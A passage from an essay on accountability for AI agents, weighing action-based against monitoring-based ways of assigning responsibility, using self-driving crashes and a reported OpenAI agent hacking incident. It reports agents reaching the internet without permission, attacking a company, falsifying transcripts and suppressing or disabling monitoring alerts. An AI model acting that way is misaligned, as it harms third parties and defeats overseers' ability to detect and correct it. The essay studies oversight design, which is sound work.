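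METR's investigation covered what the agents did, but not OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says any important redactions are marked. The public therefore has an independent account of who acted, but depends largely on OpenAI to learn who was watching and what they noticed.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. The suit alleges that OpenAI built agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect users (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). In August, Alabama had issued a subpoena over what *Attorney General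 Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) called a "complete lack of oversight". OpenAI replied to California that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. California sued the company, whereas the criminal case in Tempe was against the person who had been told to watch.

### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

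In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*. The maker or operator of a machine that learns may be unable to predict or control its behaviour. It then seems unfair to hold them responsible, and there is nobody else to hold responsible. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

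None of the three cases is a clear example. Uber expected its system to fail sometimes, so it put an operator in the car. In the Hugging Face case, the parties disagree about what anyone could have predicted. California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), while OpenAI describes a rare and unexpected combination of impossible test tasks, very persistent agents and messages that drew other agents away from their goals.

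The disagreement depends partly on how one describes the harm. Few people could have predicted an attack on that company by that route. But agents had already reached the internet without permission in May, so OpenAI had reason to expect that they might do it again.

In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that people had been using the term "responsibility gap" for four different problems. The examples in the table apply their distinctions to the branch cleanup.

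| Gap | What is missing | In the branch cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | The user, the team and the agent's maker all behaved reasonably |
| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain the action to those it affected | The user can't tell a colleague why the agent chose her branch |
| Public accountability | An institution that can explain itself to citizens | A public agency can't say why its website lost an urgent repair |
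| Active responsibility | Somebody who is aware of a duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to carry it out | Nobody on the team thinks that watching the server is their job |

The two classifications help with different gaps. A record of who approved and carried out each action helps people explain afterwards what happened, which narrows the two accountability gaps. Assigning someone to watch narrows the active responsibility gap, because that person has a duty before anything goes wrong. Judging culpability usually requires knowing both who approved and carried out the action and who was assigned to watch.

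Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies technology and society, described the opposite danger in 2019, in which the wrong person gets the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. A liability sponge is much the same thing. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447.

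The Tempe operator only partly fits Elish's description, because she could have put her phone away. But she had no power over Uber's decisions to remove the second operator or deactivate Volvo's braking, and she alone faced criminal charges. Someone who asks only whether the watcher was careless can miss that a person at fault can still absorb blame that belongs to others.

### Having to answer without being at fault

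Baum and colleagues, who developed anticipatory oversight, try to close the responsibility gap by separating the duty to answer for harm from blame. Under what they call *strict moral answerability*, a person who sets an agent to work owes an account of any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. They build on the work of the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's four contributors.

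Their example is again the research leader whose secretary agent has been declining meetings with students. A student who can't get a meeting has the standing to demand an explanation. The research leader can reply in several ways:

- She can justify the refusals, by showing that urgent commitments really did come first.
- She can offer an excuse, by admitting that her instructions were inadequate but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known.
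- She can deny that the agent caused the harm, or show that her role didn't require her to guard against it.
- If none of these is true, she can acknowledge the harm and apologise, and she may also deserve blame.

The student still has a right to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed the requests. This matters because a technical explanation of an AI agent's choices is often unavailable.

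The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can be answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened, and that nobody has that opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that the research leader may have had no chance to stop one unexpected leak, but she had earlier chances to take precautions against leaks in general, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against a harm.

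Kiener's reply is persuasive when useful precautions exist. When none exist, the earlier opportunity is just the choice of whether to use the agent at all, and Baum and colleagues accept that it may then be right to wait. If people are answerable because they could take precautions, a watcher such as the Tempe operator is answerable for looking at a phone, and Uber is answerable for the precautions that only Uber could take.

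Baum and colleagues hold that when several parties are answerable, each is fully answerable. If the research leader's agent leaks a manuscript because the provider's software ignored her instructions, she and the provider each owe a complete account. The Miami jury had to divide fault into percentages because it was awarding money. Baum and colleagues leave it to others to decide who pays.

Strict answerability requires somebody to respond, but the response may be of little use. For example, OpenAI's statement that every major laboratory faces the same problem is closer to an excuse than a justification, since it doesn't explain why the tests resumed on 7 July. An accountability gap can also remain if the only person who owes an answer had no realistic way to prevent the harm, because their explanation does little to prevent the next one.

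The theory also covers only situations where one person oversees one or more agents. Baum and colleagues expressly exclude agents that work jointly, oversight shared among several people, and cases where an institution is in charge, all of which were present in the Hugging Face break-in.

### What sorting by action loses

The next table applies both classifications to the three cases, then adds the people whom neither would identify.

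| Case | Who acts? | Who watches? | Whom do both leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The system drives; the operator can take over | The operator | Managers who removed the second operator |
| Key Largo | The system steers; the driver presses the accelerator | The driver | Those at Tesla who decided where Autopilot would work |
| Hugging Face | Agents, with no person approving each action | Security tools and on-call staff, who each see part of the activity | Whoever decided to resume the tests |

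Sorting by action works especially poorly when harm builds up over many steps. Suppose a different person had approved the requests of each of the 700 agents. Each approver might have seen only a small part of the attack, and every request might have looked like ordinary test work. Even a complete log would be of little help in finding someone who could have prevented the harm, because nobody would have approved the attack as a whole.

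A failure to act is also hard to find in a record of actions. The Tempe operator did almost nothing to the car until 0.02 seconds before the impact, when she began to steer. A classification by who acts records that she *could* have taken over. She differs from the many other people who also failed to stop the car because Uber had given her the job of watching it. The on-call staff on 27 June differ slightly because they considered stopping the test and advised against it, and that decision left a record. If they had never looked at the alert, there might have been nothing to record.

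The third loss occurs when someone approves an action without being able to see what it affects. In the branch cleanup, the log shows that the user approved the delete command. If the colleague asks why, the user may only be able to say that the prompt looked fine. Only whoever decided that the prompt would show a pattern instead of a list of branches could give a better answer, and that person's name is not in the log.

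### Looking for earlier decisions

Defenders of sorting by action can reply that these examples define "action" too narrowly. Removing the second operator was an action, as were deactivating Volvo's automatic braking, letting drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and resuming the hacking tests. Investigators can find out who made such decisions and when. If a classification covers the whole chain of decisions, including the decision to let an agent run without approval, it will usually identify a person or company that could have prevented the harm.

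This is a strong reply, and it fits how investigators and courts work. The NTSB identified several of Uber's earlier decisions, and the plaintiffs in Miami built much of their case on Tesla's. The reply also avoids the unfairness of judging someone by a few seconds of inattention.

But almost every harm follows a long chain of earlier decisions, and a classification has to help people choose among them. Uber also chose the Volvo, the route and the hour. Removing the second operator stands out because it weakened the monitoring, so an investigator needs to know about the monitoring to see why that decision mattered. The usual action-based schemes don't cover these earlier decisions anyway. They record whether the current user is an approver or an observer, but not who decided on that role.

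### What sorting by monitoring loses

A classification that names a watcher makes it easy to blame that person for failing at a job nobody could do. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' message board over about five days. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 194 hours, so even two people working in shifts around the clock could not have kept up. If OpenAI had assigned one engineer to watch the board, that engineer would have had almost no chance of doing the job.

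Reading the records afterwards was difficult too. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. A watcher who depends on an agent's own transcript may be reading something the agent has altered.

Problems can also go unaddressed when monitoring is split between teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew in late May" that models were reaching the internet. OpenAI's own account is that an internal team saw it, but that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Both accounts may be accurate, since one team can have information that another needs but lacks. Each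 group was monitoring something, so a table that listed them all as monitors would overstate the coverage.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI has promised closer monitoring of its models' reasoning and alerts to staff within 30 minutes. Faster alerts would have helped when nobody had noticed the agents, but would have made less difference on 27 June, when staff received the alert and let the test continue.

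European law could produce similar divisions. Nannini and colleagues point out that when a company builds an agent on another company's model, the AI Act treats the model and the agent separately and gives different duties to the model's provider, the agent's provider and the deployer. Suppose an update to the model makes a recruitment agent harsher towards candidates with career breaks. The model's provider may be looking for large-scale dangers, the agent's provider for software faults and the employer for individual mistakes. All three could monitor properly and still miss the change.

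Sharing the job can also weaken each person's sense of duty. The watcher in the earlier examples catches 85 per cent of dangerous actions, so two such watchers who make their mistakes independently would together catch about 98 per cent. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 54 per cent, together they catch 79 per cent, which is less than one careful watcher catches alone. Adding a second watcher helps only if each still catches more than about 61 per cent. After a miss, each can also say that they expected the other to notice.

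Those figures are invented, and the evidence from Tempe suggests the opposite. The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator increased the demands on the first and took away a safeguard. It approved of Uber's decision after the crash to bring back a second operator and monitor operators' attention as they drove. Two watchers probably work best when each has a separate task, such as one watching the road and the other the system, because then neither can assume the other is doing the same job.

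Finally, a monitoring-based classification can list software as the watcher, as several entries in the table of permission modes do. Software can detect a dangerous command, but it can't compensate a colleague, lose its job or feel remorse. It may also stop working without anyone noticing. According to Boone, California's complaint refers to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If a classification lists only a program as the watcher, readers can't tell from it who must answer when the program fails.

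### Who answers for an impossible job?

The best reply in defence of monitoring is to add a rule that whoever assigns the watching must answer for whether it can be done. Passi and Singh recommend something similar when they tell organisations to assign oversight only with the time, training, authority and expertise it needs. The rule would also make the organisation answerable for assigning oversight without them. A company that gives an engineer 1,200 agents to watch would have to explain the assignment before it could criticise the engineer.

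A watcher who had a workable job and neglected it would still be answerable. Under this rule, the Tempe operator answers for watching television, and Uber answers for relying on a lone operator whom it seldom checked. The NTSB found that an attentive person would have had time to react, but that doesn't settle whether the job was workable, because the hard part was staying attentive. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, on the second lap of a fixed route, and in laboratory studies most of the decline in vigilance happens within about that time.

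Tesla assigned the monitoring of Autopilot to its customers. It couldn't choose them or arrange their shifts, but it could design the car to check their attention and block Autopilot on unsuitable roads. A company in this position is responsible for whether drivers can realistically do the monitoring, and that responsibility mostly concerns the car's design.

To judge the alert of 27 June properly, OpenAI's on-call staff would have needed to know what another team had seen in May. If nobody had told them, the people who organised the monitoring are more answerable than the people who received the alert.

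One objection is that watchers could cite every miss as proof that the job was impossible, and so never have to answer for anything. A company can address this by measuring how many dangerous actions watchers catch before anything goes wrong, for instance by planting errors. Suppose the tests show that a conscientious watcher catches 85 per cent. Over 20 dangerous actions, the chance of at least one miss is about 96 per cent, so the company should expect misses, and a single miss is poor evidence of neglect. Catching only 20 per cent when colleagues in the same job catch 85 per cent is stronger evidence.

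A company might also avoid the rule by assigning nobody to watch an agent. The rule therefore needs to make whoever puts an agent to work responsible for watching it until somebody else accepts the job. The same default applies when a team uses an automated reviewer, so the record should also name a person or organisation who answers for what the reviewer misses. This would also narrow the gaps between watchers, because whoever started the agent would remain responsible for anything nobody else had taken on.

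The rule can make more than one party answerable. In the branch cleanup, the user started the agent, so they had to either watch it, limit what it could reach, or find someone who could watch the server. The agent's maker is answerable for deciding what the automated reviewer could see and for what it told users they could rely on the reviewer to do. If the team lead had allowed agents on the shared server without saying who should watch them, the colleague who lost her branch could also ask the team lead for an explanation.
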